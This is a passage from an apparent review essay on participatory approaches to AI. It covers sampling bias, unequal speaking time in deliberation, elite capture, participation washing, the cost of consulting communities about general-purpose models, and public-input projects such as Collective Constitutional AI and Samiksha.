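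Einstein and colleagues compared the speakers' views with the results of a statewide referendum on housing and found that the speakers were much more opposed than the public. The comparison is imperfect, because voters answered a general question while speakers were often discussing a building near their homes, and people can favour housing in general but not next door. Still, the researchers had good reason to expect a gap, because a new building burdens its neighbours while its benefits are spread thinly over many people. Some of the people who would gain most are future residents who live in other towns and may never hear of the meeting.

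Some people also attend repeatedly. Rolheiser and Saiz (2020), in *Is Participatory Democracy Representative?*, surveyed voters at annual town meetings in Massachusetts and found that 60% said they had attended the last five. An organiser who holds five full meetings may therefore hear mostly from the same people each time.

Self-selection is less of a problem for finding issues than for estimating how common they are. The housing speakers raised many issues, from trees to traffic, which would help a planner who wanted a list of possible objections. But the share of speakers who object is not a reliable estimate of the share of residents who do. A developer who invites comments on a chatbot faces the same risk, though the bias may not be towards opposition, since enthusiasts may be the most eager to try a new AI system.

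### Whom AI projects recruit

Kim and colleagues reviewed recruitment in 37 AI projects. Twenty-four recruited people who would use the system's output, 23 recruited people who supplied or labelled data, and only 14 recruited people about whom the system would make decisions. A project could count in several categories. The researchers chose the projects for variety, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

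Twenty-two projects recruited participants through organisations such as charities, universities and employers, and ten through personal networks. Seventeen used public channels such as social media, posters and radio. Only 17 of the 37 projects documented how they recruited every group of participants. For the other 20, readers cannot fully judge whether the participants were independent of one another or how closely they resembled the people affected.

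Kim and colleagues also interviewed five AI researchers, whom they found partly through their own networks. All five relied heavily on personal contacts. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any collaborations. Another regretted leaving out a group because the formalities might have added years to the project, and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. This is right when the aim is to discover problems, since one useful report is enough, but it would be wrong to treat such a sample's answers as the group's opinion.

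Even a careful team can end up with a narrow sample, as the Samiksha project in India did. Its 15 question writers were regular chatbot users, nearly all with a university education, and Hamna and colleagues report that 11 were women. They knew what it is like to ask a chatbot for help, but none was over 36, and one of the project's topics was elderly care. A young woman can write a good question about her grandmother's medicines but may not think of the questions her grandmother would ask.

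In the formula, $s$ was zero for older people and for people who had never used a chatbot, so hiring 1,500 similar writers would not have helped. The project partly made up for this by interviewing health organisations, many of which work directly with poor and rural communities. The organisations could report problems that the writers had never met, but only if the organisations knew about them.

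Research on participatory AI has a similar gap on a larger scale. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviews 26 papers on social justice, 17 of them by researchers based in the United States. This does not show where the participants lived, but Lupetti and colleagues also note that people with low literacy or little time are usually excluded. Those people are unlikely to answer an invitation to a workshop.

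### Affected people who never use the system

Many people affected by a system do not use it, so a developer who recruits only from a list of users will miss them. Kim and colleagues describe a tool for healthcare workers whose designers did not recruit patients, because patients were harder to involve and had a less direct connection to the tool. But the tool's mistakes can harm patients directly. If it fails to detect that a patient is getting worse, the nurse gets no alert and the patient gets no treatment.

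Developers can often find such people in the records of the decisions. A hospital knows which patients its tool has scored, and a welfare office knows who has applied. Finding them is harder when no record exists. The food charity in Pittsburgh had no contact details for the people who ate its food, and a chatbot company has no list of the husbands, children and neighbours its users ask about.

### People who refuse

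Refusals can distort a sample that started out random. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 affected people chosen at random, 300 take part, and 60 of those (20%) object to the system. The share of all 1,000 who would object could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 700 would, to 76%, if all of them would. Inviting more people would not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

The truth is probably far from either extreme, but people often refuse to take part for reasons connected with the system. In the Thai eye clinics, patients stayed out of the study because they feared being sent to a distant hospital. A researcher questioning only participants would have missed many of the patients who most minded having to travel that far.

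Kim and colleagues found that researchers rarely write about failed recruitment, although their interviewees had many stories of it. One interviewee suggested that refusal can reflect a deeper mistrust of researchers and their institutions. A developer can at least record how many people it invited and how many refused. It can also ask those who refuse for a one-sentence reason, which takes them a minute and may reveal more than another hour with the volunteers.

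### Disagreement within the group

Women like the nine in the city's example may disagree about what the chatbot should do with their conversations. Most might want them deleted, while one in ten wants them kept as evidence for a court. Even if everyone speaks freely, a sample of nine will include nobody from that minority 39% of the time. The city would need 29 women for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A targeted sample large enough to find a group's main problem can therefore be too small to show that the group disagrees about the solution.

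Studies that looked for disagreement within a community often found it. The disabled annotators in *DisaBench* disagreed about pity, and the Indian health organisations disagreed about reassurance. A developer that recruits one representative from each community will hear only one of these views and may mistake it for the whole community's view.

Averaging the answers would not help either, because a compromise such as deleting conversations after a month would leave the first woman in danger for weeks and destroy the second woman's evidence. A setting that each woman can change would serve both, but the city will probably think of it only if its testers recorded the minority's answer.

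## Who speaks and who is heard

A test can recruit the right people and still fail to learn what they know. Suppose the city invites a woman whose partner reads her phone to a workshop on its benefits chatbot. More confident participants may do most of the talking. If the city asks a charity to speak for her instead, the charity may have other priorities. Or she may explain the danger clearly to officials who have already decided that the chatbot will store every conversation. All three are forms of capture, in which a few well-placed people or the sponsor control a process that is supposed to give others a say. They need different remedies, since a better chairperson cannot reopen a decision the city has already made.

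### Speaking time in groups of five

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, studied who speaks in small groups. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. Each group discussed how to share the money its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. A group could, for example, let everyone keep their own earnings or guarantee a minimum to all. The members then voted by secret ballot, and a roll of the dice determined whether the decision required a majority or a unanimous vote.

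Discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average. If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have had 20% of the time.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

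In a 25-minute discussion under majority rule, a lone woman would have spoken for just over three minutes and each man for nearly five and a half. Under unanimity, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Karpowitz and colleagues think this is because a group that needs every vote has a reason to hear from everyone. But unanimity also helped lone men. The average woman's share of the time under unanimity stayed close to 18% however many women were in the group, so the large gap in the last row comes from the lone man, who took 29%.

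After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. People who had talked more got more votes. The table below shows how often a woman came first or tied for first. The last column shows roughly how often this would happen if sex made no difference, ignoring ties.

| Women in the group | Majority rule | Unanimity | If sex made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
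| 1 or 2 | 13% | 25% | about 28% |
| 3 or 4 | 73% | 53% | about 70% |

The percentages come from few groups, so the difference between 13% and 25% is two groups out of 16 versus four out of 16. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Contrary to their prediction, women under majority rule still spoke less when they were three out of five. All the participants were white, nobody moderated the discussions, and people may expect men to know more about the subject discussed. The general finding that the decision rule and the number of women matter together is more secure than any single figure.

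Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant suggest in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that negative interruptions can reduce a speaker's influence. When women were few and groups decided by majority rule, the interruptions women received while speaking were negative on balance, and both they and others then saw them as less influential.

A tester's speaking time probably affects how much weight a problem gets more than whether it is discovered. Someone with three minutes can say "my partner reads my phone", but may not have time to persuade four people who like being able to reread their old conversations. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that several members of a disadvantaged group need to express its view, more than once, which is difficult when only one member is present.

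### Why Deliberative Polls look better

A Deliberative Poll brings together a random sample of the public to read balanced briefing material, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. Participants fill in private questionnaires before and after. Researchers pooled data from 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups, to see whether the groups had moved towards the opinions their more advantaged members held at the start.

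Suppose a group's average support for a policy is 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the men's average is 0.80. If the group's average ends at 0.65, it has moved towards the men's, and the researchers would count this as domination. They made the same comparison for people with more education and people with higher incomes.

Groups moved towards the advantaged members between 44.7% and 48.5% of the time, depending on the kind of advantage, and the average movement was never more than 0.015 in either direction. Individuals still changed their answers, by 0.20 on average, but advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other.

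The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. A group can end up further from the men's original opinion even if the men did most of the talking. The settings also differed in ways that should make a Deliberative Poll fairer. Its participants have moderators, do not have to reach a joint decision and are discouraged from taking shows of hands, so they have less reason to go along with an emerging majority. The groups of five had to agree on a rule that affected their own pay, and they had no one to bring in a quiet member. Any of these differences might explain the better result, but comparing the two studies cannot show which one does.

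The Deliberative Polls also measured opinions on questions the organisers had written beforehand. If nobody had thought to ask about phones that a partner can read, the questionnaires would not show whether anyone raised the subject or whether the group listened. The result is good evidence that a well-run discussion can weigh known options fairly, but much weaker evidence that it brings out a value the organisers have missed.

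Advantaged participants may also have more influence because they can argue their case better. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people taking up well-reasoned arguments. That is mostly a good sign, but a woman who can say only that the chatbot frightens her may know more about the danger than a fluent speaker who gives three reasons for keeping it.

### People who speak for others

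Many AI projects never consult the people they affect. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers played the part of children and actors played patients. One interviewee relied on policymakers to summarise what affected users were saying, and another relied on colleagues at a technology company who came from a similar background. Even when a project recruits affected people, engineers often hear from them through specialists in user research. One researcher on the engineering side said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

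Charities and other civil-society organisations are a more credible choice, and projects often recruit through them. But if the organisation decides whom to send, the developer may hear from its director, its most articulate member or whoever is available, and so get only one person's account of what the members want.

The largest body of evidence on local representatives comes from development aid. Mansuri and Rao (2013), in *Localizing Development*, reviewed almost 500 studies for the World Bank, which had put nearly $85 billion into local participation over a decade. They found that participants tended to be male, and to be richer, better educated and better connected than other people, and that the poor often benefited less. Elite capture tended to be worse in remote, unequal places where few people could read. The Indonesian villages that chose who would receive a small payment did not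 show this pattern.

One study in their review shows how a sponsor's support can change who represents a community. A project in rural Kenya gave training and farm supplies to self-help groups, most of whose members were poor women with little schooling. It spent $674 per group, while a typical group outside the project had $243 in assets. The supported groups attracted new members who were more educated and more likely to have income from formal jobs, and these newcomers took over leadership positions. Older women, among the most vulnerable members, were disproportionately likely to leave. An AI company that pays a small charity generously for its advice could cause a similar change, and by the second year it might be consulting different people at the same charity.

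A privileged representative can still serve others well, though. Mansuri and Rao describe a study of community boards in Indonesia where boards dominated by the elite delivered more to the poor than apparently more equal boards. The researchers distinguished elite control, where well-placed people are in charge, from elite capture, where they use that control to benefit themselves. The communities in the study were unusually cohesive, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

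The evidence from Jamaica is harder to interpret. The project that a social fund paid for matched what most residents had wanted in only two of five communities, and better-connected people were more likely to get their choice. Yet about 80% of respondents said afterwards that they were satisfied, which fits two explanations. Local leaders may have understood better than their neighbours what was needed and feasible, or, as critics of this reading reply, poor villagers may not dare to criticise a project that local leaders support.

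Intermediaries also know things that no single affected person does. Suppose an adviser at a women's shelter has handled 200 cases, and 2% of such cases involve a partner who reads the woman's messages. The chance that she has met at least one is

$$1-0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

A randomly chosen client would have a 2% chance of knowing about the problem from her own life. The adviser can also describe it without identifying anyone, which matters when speaking up could get a woman hurt. Bondre summarises a Danish project on job placement in which data scientists first assumed they should build algorithms to profile individual jobseekers. Caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. They had seen enough cases to question the purpose of the system, though jobseekers might have named a third problem.

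One person's memory and interests shape all 200 of the adviser's cases, so they are not equivalent to 200 separate witnesses. She knows only women who came to the shelter. She might also want the chatbot to keep conversations as evidence for court, while most of her clients want it to delete them. A developer can reduce this risk by asking her for anonymous cases as well as her recommendation, and by asking a second organisation with no stake in the first one's answer.

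### When the sponsor keeps the decision

A fair discussion among well-chosen people can still be about the wrong question. In an Indonesian programme that Mansuri and Rao describe, some villages chose a local project at a public meeting and others by secret ballot. In both cases, people chose from a list drawn up with the village elite present. The method made no difference to which kind of project won, but people were more satisfied after a ballot, perhaps because they liked having a say or because they had learned more about the options. Either way, greater satisfaction with the same kinds of project would suit a sponsor that cared only about appearances.

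Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the misuse of participation for appearances "participation washing". For example, some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but experts can hold the workshop, collect the permit and ignore what people said. Sloane and colleagues also argue that many people already take part in AI through unpaid work, such as labelling photographs to pass a website's security check, and that developers should acknowledge this work as participation. These people improve a system but have little power over the terms of their work. Sloane and colleagues ask developers to get consent for this work and pay for it, to fit consultations to their setting, and to keep a public database of participation that failed.

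AI companies' own consultations have some of these weaknesses. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with setting new precedents by asking for public input. But the companies set the agenda, the results don't bind them, and some consultations excluded people who knew nothing about AI. Excluding them is particularly damaging to the search for missing values, because AI's decisions can still affect them. *The Right to AI* (2025) likewise finds that many participatory projects share knowledge more than power.

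Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that objections are lost partly in the paperwork. They compared 22 documents from three American cases: Allegheny County's child welfare model, Detroit's Project Green Light surveillance programme, and Oakland's rules on police surveillance technology. Agencies record participation as attendance figures, themes and compliance reports. A comment like "The alerts should be clearer" fits under a theme, but these formats have no place for "Do not build this", so the official record can contain plenty of community input and no opposition. This would explain why Allegheny County's summary of its consultation on Hello Baby had five themes and none about whether to make predictions at all.

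Documents show what an agency wrote down, but not what its officials discussed or why they decided as they did. The authors also chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the cases cannot show how common it is. They say Oakland, where participation partly worked, shows where the problem moves to and does not count against their theory. If exceptions can be explained this way, the theory is difficult to test. The narrower claim about records is still easy to check in any one project by comparing what participants said with the published summary.

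### Should participants be able to stop a system?

Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop its welfare algorithm, but the city was free to carry on. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that such participation needs "teeth", because people whom developers can ignore depend on the developers' goodwill. For them, real power would include being able to refuse a system altogether. They propose stronger regulation, outside audits and new forms of ownership, with representative groups taking part instead of everyone. Existing law does little of this. According to Bondre, the EU AI Act's provisions on risk management and on assessing the impact on people's rights do not explicitly require participation.

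In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for broader and deeper participation. He argues that such participation rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

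Much of the disagreement is about when people are owed a say. Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise Himmelreich as arguing that the heavy demands of democratic participation are justified where there is coercion, where the effects are pervasive, or where people are bound together in a cooperative system. He thinks AI adds none of these. A welfare office that uses an algorithm, for example, was already coercive without it. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, and that this is a form of coercion. That is a very broad definition of coercion, since people cannot opt out of electricity either. But the reply is stronger for someone who needs benefits and has to apply through the city's chatbot.

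A further objection concerns mandate. Nobody elected the 15 members of Amsterdam's council to decide for everyone else. With a veto, they could have overruled a city government that answers to all its voters, including people on benefits who wanted the algorithm. This is a good argument against a permanent veto over an elected body, but a weaker one against a veto over a private chatbot, where the alternative to an unelected panel is an unelected company. It also doesn't cover cases where a majority gladly accepts a convenience that endangers a few people. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, and note that people still disagree about what democratising AI means.

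People can report a fault without a mandate to represent anyone else. For example, a woman whose partner reads her phone can tell the city, and the city can check whether she is right. A mandate is needed only when someone has to decide what to give up to protect her. One compromise would let affected people delay a launch and refer the dispute to an elected body or a regulator, which would have to decide in public.

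Legal force also depends on who can use it. Pandey and Saxena point out that a trade union independent of the employer backed the agreement that came out of the Scandinavian UTOPIA project. Oakland's ordinance is among the strongest American laws on community control of surveillance, but its organisers recognised at once that the exception for "exigent circumstances" was a way around it.

### Countermeasures

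If participants record their opinions privately before they meet, a dominant speaker cannot erase them. The organiser can compare answers from before and after the discussion, as in the Deliberative Polls, to see whether the group moved towards the views of its most confident members. People who find writing hard can leave a voice note. Private answers protect the record more than the discussion, since a woman who has written down her problem may still get only three minutes to explain it.

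In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, women spoke for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority, while men gained no clear benefit from all-male groups. A city could therefore let women with violent partners meet on their own first. But other users would not hear them, so an intermediary would have to report their conclusions to the wider group. If a mixed group must vote, the experiment's results support unanimity when women are few and majority rule when they are a large majority. Under unanimity, however, the last person to disagree may come under pressure to give in. Testers who only want to find problems can avoid this by not holding a vote.

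Reserved places are another option. Mansuri and Rao report broadly positive results from quotas for women and disadvantaged groups on Indian village councils, where the quotas shifted political incentives in their favour. But those councils had real powers and regular elections, which a workshop lacks.

**Trained facilitators.** A facilitator can ask a quiet person to speak, but can also steer the answer. São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum on how to spend the money from newly discovered oil, and about 5% of adults attended small meetings with randomly assigned leaders. Groups led by women were more likely to put local clinics ahead of hospitals and to prefer saving a windfall to spending it. Because the assignment was random, the leaders probably caused the difference. Training might reduce this influence, but the experiment did not test that. Karpowitz and colleagues say moderators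 often try to get every view aired and pay less attention to whether everyone has equal time. A developer should assign several facilitators at random and compare their groups' answers, because with only one it cannot tell the community's priorities from the facilitator's.

Drawing lots for the speaking order stops the most senior person from always speaking first and setting the tone. It does not stop that person from speaking longest, so it works better with a time limit. Giving five people two minutes each would use ten minutes of a 25-minute meeting and leave 15 for open discussion. The experiment on groups of five did not vary the speaking order, so the size of any benefit is a guess.

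A sponsor could print objections in the participants' own words next to its summary. This would address the filtering that Pandey and Saxena describe, because an objection such as "do not build this" would no longer have to fit under a theme. Journalists and councillors could also see that somebody objected, though the sponsor would not have to change anything. Publication can expose people, so those at risk need to be able to object anonymously or through an organisation.

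**A duty to answer advice.** A sponsor that must answer each objection in writing still makes the decision but has to give reasons. Pandey and Saxena's argument suggests that a legal duty to respond can become routine paperwork. Outside checking may help. In an Indonesian road-building programme, the certainty of an official audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, while encouraging villagers to attend accountability meetings had a negligible effect overall. Encouraging attendance did reduce missing wages, which villagers could see for themselves, but not missing materials. The audits also made committee members' relatives more likely to get the jobs.

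The experiment studied roads, which are very different from chatbots, but it suggests that affected people and outside auditors are good at checking different things. Participants can judge whether a reply deals with their objection, and an auditor can check whether the system changed as promised. Under such a duty, Amsterdam would have had to answer its council's objection that the data processing was disproportionate.

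## What it costs, and whether it can cover general-purpose models

Amsterdam had one algorithm, one use for it and one council to answer. A company that sells a general-purpose language model has far more to cover, because people ask the same model about debts, job applications and chest pain, and the company replaces it every few months. If it tested every use with every community at every release, it would need

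$$\text{tests per year} = \text{uses} \times \text{communities} \times \text{releases per year}$$

### A worked example

Published studies give some of the costs. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, held two online discussion groups with each of four US communities. It paid each of the 44 participants $150 for two hours, an average of $1,650 per community. The hospital test of MobileWard, a patient record system for nurses, took 65 person-hours of staff time. The estimates below assume that each test costs this much in pay and staff time, and that an hour of staff time costs $100. The numbers of uses, communities and releases are also assumptions.

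| | Narrow coverage | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 20 | 100 |
| Communities | 50 | 1,000 |
| Releases per year | 4 | 4 |
| Tests per year | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Participants' pay | $6.6 million | $660 million |
| Staff time | $26 million | $2.6 billion |
| Total | $32.6 million | $3.26 billion |

A large AI company could afford the first total. The second would be a serious expense for anyone, and 1,000 communities is still a small number for a product that people use worldwide.

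The estimated cost per test is probably too low, because it leaves out STELA's recruitment firm, moderator and outside experts, and because the hospital sessions were short. But some tests are unnecessary, such as testing a homework helper with pensioners, and a minor release may not need the full set. If the company ran the full set once a year and only reran recorded questions for the other three releases, narrow coverage would cost about $8 million.

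Time may be a harder limit than money. With four releases a year, each model is current for about three months. The food charity's participants in Pittsburgh worked on their algorithm for a year, and a project that long would produce findings about a model the company had already replaced several times. Delgado and colleagues also question whether meaningful participation is feasible when developers collect data, train models and release them as fast as they do.

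### What participants give up

The table also omits unpaid contributions. The larger Samiksha project paid its question writers and scorers, but Bhat and colleagues report that the 14 civil society organisations they interviewed received no compensation. A single interview takes little time, but if five AI companies each asked a women's shelter for two hours of advice on each of four releases a year, the shelter's staff would spend 40 hours a year, a full working week, away from the women who live there.

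Some tests also require people to read insults about their own communities. For STELA, experts listed stereotypes about each community, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers had a language model generate conversations that hinted at these stereotypes, and participants rated and discussed several of the conversations. Bergman and colleagues included content warnings, made the questions optional and toned down the worst passages. These precautions did little harm to the study, because the researchers wanted borderline cases that people would disagree about. A team that needs to know how bad a model's worst answers are must have people read those answers unaltered.

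Live trials can do more serious harm. Suppose 1,000 people apply for benefits through a new chatbot, and its bad advice makes 2% of them, or 20 people, miss a deadline and lose a month's money. Launching the chatbot for 100,000 applicants without a trial would have harmed 2,000 at the same rate, so the trial is the better choice overall. But the 20 people needed the benefit and may not have felt free to refuse to take part. The city can keep the old application route open, have staff check the chatbot's advice and promise to backdate any payment lost through its mistakes. However, each precaution makes the trial less like ordinary use. If staff correct every error, the trial won't show how uncorrected errors affect applicants.

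### Why participation and scale pull apart

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, identify three differences between commercial AI and community participation. Companies develop a system centrally, while participatory projects spread development across many places. Companies consult groups they can define statistically, such as adults in certain age and income brackets, while participatory projects work with groups that define themselves, such as a tenants' association. Companies also tend to value public input as a means to something else, while the participatory tradition values it for its own sake.

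The second difference matters most for finding missing values. A survey firm can recruit 500 women aged 25 to 40 within days, but it probably has no category for women whose partners read their phones.

Young and colleagues think these tensions depend on how people have organised AI development so far. They argue that participation needs infrastructure of its own, just as commercial AI needed heavy investment in infrastructure to reach its present scale. This could mean standing panels, interpreters and long-term funding for community organisations. Each test would then cost less, because nobody would have to recruit a new panel for every release, but the investment would not give a company a reason to act on what the panel told it.

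### A layer between the model and its uses

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, doubt that communities can do much to shape the base model directly. They reviewed existing methods, including red teaming and public votes on principles, and found that most let people inform adjustments to a model but not decide what data it learns from or what it is for. They attribute this "participatory ceiling" partly to companies having little incentive to share control, especially when they are not liable for what others do with their products. The other reason they give is that participation depends on knowledge of a particular setting, while developers want a base model to work in all settings. For example, a teacher can say much more about a tutoring tool in her own classroom than about whether a model should put "being respectful" above "conveying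 clear intentions".

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose a middle layer, which they call the "subfloor", for each field such as health care or journalism. Nonprofits, unions, local governments or advocacy groups would mostly own it. In their medical example, clinics want software that transcribes appointments. Patient organisations pool recordings of their communities' dialects and accents, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and list the risks to check. Black midwives, for instance, might identify dangers in maternity care. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether it wants the tool, and tests only what is specific to its own setting.

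This would lower the cost. If the 20 uses under narrow coverage fall into four fields, testing each field instead of each use would cut the number of tests from 4,000 to 800 and the cost to about $6.5 million. If every use also gets a local check that costs a fifth as much as a full test, the total is about $13 million, 60% less than fully testing every use. The middle layer could also organise field tests. In the finance example, people from groups at high risk of wrongly declined payments would try the system in everyday use, and a hotline would collect complaints from everyone else.

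The three examples are hypothetical, though the researchers discussed each with someone who knows the field. In related practical work, Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project to design a language model under journalists' control. The project exposed tensions between one-size-fits-all models and the way journalists work.

The proposal suits a hospital that buys an application better than a person who opens a general chatbot. The woman in CIP's example, whose husband hits her, typed her question into the chatbot without going through a clinic or legal charity. To help her, the company would have to run tests written by domestic violence organisations and delay any release that failed. Suresh and colleagues want developers to respond to demands from the middle layer, but their account of the incentives suggests that many won't do so voluntarily. They hope that organisations acting together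 will be harder to ignore. They concede that a middle layer with a very large remit could become as centralised as the companies, and that it is unclear who would be responsible when a fault in the base model harms someone downstream.

### Making local findings go further

A company can also apply what a few people have reported to many more cases by turning the reports into a benchmark, having an LLM judge apply the criteria, or writing principles and training a model on them. Or it can ask more people simpler questions.

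*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model at Anthropic using principles that members of the public had voted for. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The table compares these projects with STELA and the 2026 round of Samiksha.

| Project | People | Method | What changed | Field test reported |
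|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Proposed principles and voted on them | An experimental model | None; paid raters compared answers |
| Bergman and colleagues | 44 people from four US communities | Discussed chatbot answers in eight groups | No model; the project produced 38 rules | None |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each prompt | The Model Spec | None |
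| Bhat and colleagues | Native speakers of 11 languages and 14 organisations | Wrote 23,785 questions and scored answers | No model; the project produced a benchmark and adjusted two LLM judges | None |

### Benchmarks and LLM judges

A benchmark preserves the questions people asked, and any developer can reuse them, but it usually leaves out the rest of the conversation, as Samiksha's single-turn test did. Bhat and colleagues plan separate tests for questions whose answers depend on where the user lives. They also say that evaluations like theirs need to be combined with deployment studies, research with users and measurements of impact.

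Benchmarks also become less informative once a model has trained on their questions, because a high score may then mean only that the model has seen them before. To reduce this risk, Bhat and colleagues chose open models, except for GPT-5.

Even this large project could not pay people to score every answer. The 14 models that people assessed would have produced about 333,000 answers to the full set of questions, but people individually scored just under 32,000. For nine of the models, they scored roughly 1,000 answers each, or about 23 per combination of language and subject. That is enough for a rough overall ranking, but not for judging how well one of those models answers legal questions in Assamese.

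LLM judges can score every answer, but they agree only weakly with people. Samiksha's judges agreed with each other 92% of the time in side-by-side comparisons, but judges can agree with each other and still be wrong about what people want. A judge can apply a community's criterion to a million answers, but the community has to supply it. If a developer then trains a model to score well with the judge, the model will be trained towards the judge's preferences even where they differ from the community's.

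### Principles chosen by vote

Written principles can influence a model's behaviour more directly, because developers can train on them. Participants in Huang and colleagues' project used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model could not do.

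They then selected statements by "group-aware consensus". Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the score for each statement was

$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

A statement with 95% support in group A and 40% in group B scores 0.38, even if group A is much larger, which is below the effective cut-off of 0.723. This scoring protects a sizeable minority whose members vote alike.

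The process does little for a small group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. In an invented example, 20 participants have violent partners, and all of them oppose a statement that a chatbot should remember everything its users tell it. If they belong to a voting group of 700, they lower that group's support by less than three percentage points. If nearly everyone else likes the statement, it becomes a principle.

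Anthropic's researchers trained two models that differed only in whether their principles came from the public or the company. About half of the concepts in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility, including for disabled people. The model with the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark. It did about as well as the other model on general knowledge and mathematics, so better reasoning is unlikely to explain the lower bias. But a model trained to be impartial may simply be more willing to answer that there isn't enough information, which is the right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions.

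The same model was two to three percentage points worse than the other at reflecting Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer surveys the way they do. A developer who measured success by how closely a model's opinions matched the public's would have counted this as a failure.

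Paid raters found the two models about equally helpful and slightly preferred the company's version on harmlessness. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they recommend further testing with end users. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Someone who votes for impartiality probably has elections in mind and may not want a chatbot to be impartial between a woman and the husband who hits her.

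### Principles from small groups

STELA's discussions kept more of the context but involved far fewer people. In one sample conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that after five years in industry the user is no longer "considered underprivileged". One participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and suggested where to ask. Another worried that the reply could discourage people from higher education. A general rule against making assumptions about users covers the first point but little of the second.

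Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with published rules for three companies' models. Ten of the 38 concerned impartiality, but none of the 57 rules for Anthropic's Claude did. So the focus groups and the public vote, with different people and methods, found much the same gap in the principles Anthropic was using at the time. This is good evidence that participation can reveal something missing from a developer's written target, even without a field test.

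The choice of material also shaped the results. STELA's samples came from stereotypes and offensive speech, so participants predictably talked about fairness and did not raise privacy or political participation, which Anthropic's rules included. The researchers partly corrected for this by asking the first group from each community what was missing and using the answers to prepare the second group's samples.

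### Surveys across countries

OpenAI had participants rank answers and explain their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. This may overstate their agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which it probably relied on where the Spec was vague. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

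OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It had also chosen the prompts itself, so the consultation was better at measuring disagreement on subjects the company already considered contentious than at finding new ones. Participants' written explanations still helped. From the explanations about one conversation, a researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, an inference the automated analysis missed. But OpenAI notes that reading explanations this way will not scale well to more participants.

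About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of 37 for each of the other 18 countries. A sample of 37 would include, on average, less than one member of a group that makes up 2% of the country's population. The PRISM dataset is somewhat larger, with feedback from 1,500 people of varied backgrounds. According to *CALMA* (2025), PRISM shows that different groups want models to follow different norms. Averaging people's answers would hide these differences. Keeping each person's answers separate preserves them, but a developer still has to choose a default.

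Young (2025), in *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People*, discusses forums that Meta and Stanford University ran with thousands of participants around the world on questions such as whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots. She thinks such projects reach an admirable scale but stay very abstract and risk diluting the concerns of the people most affected. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, comment on OpenAI's earlier Democratic Inputs programme, which funded outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public. Suresh and colleagues found that many of those projects gave no explicit guidance on how to use the results. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

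A company could use these cheaper methods for most cases and save field tests for the most dangerous ones. In the worked example, narrow coverage means 1,000 combinations of use and community. Testing 50 of them in the field at each release would cost about $1.6 million a year, and covering them all would take five years. By then the company would have released 20 models, so for most combinations it would be assuming that a fault absent from one model is also absent from its successors.

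### What the law requires

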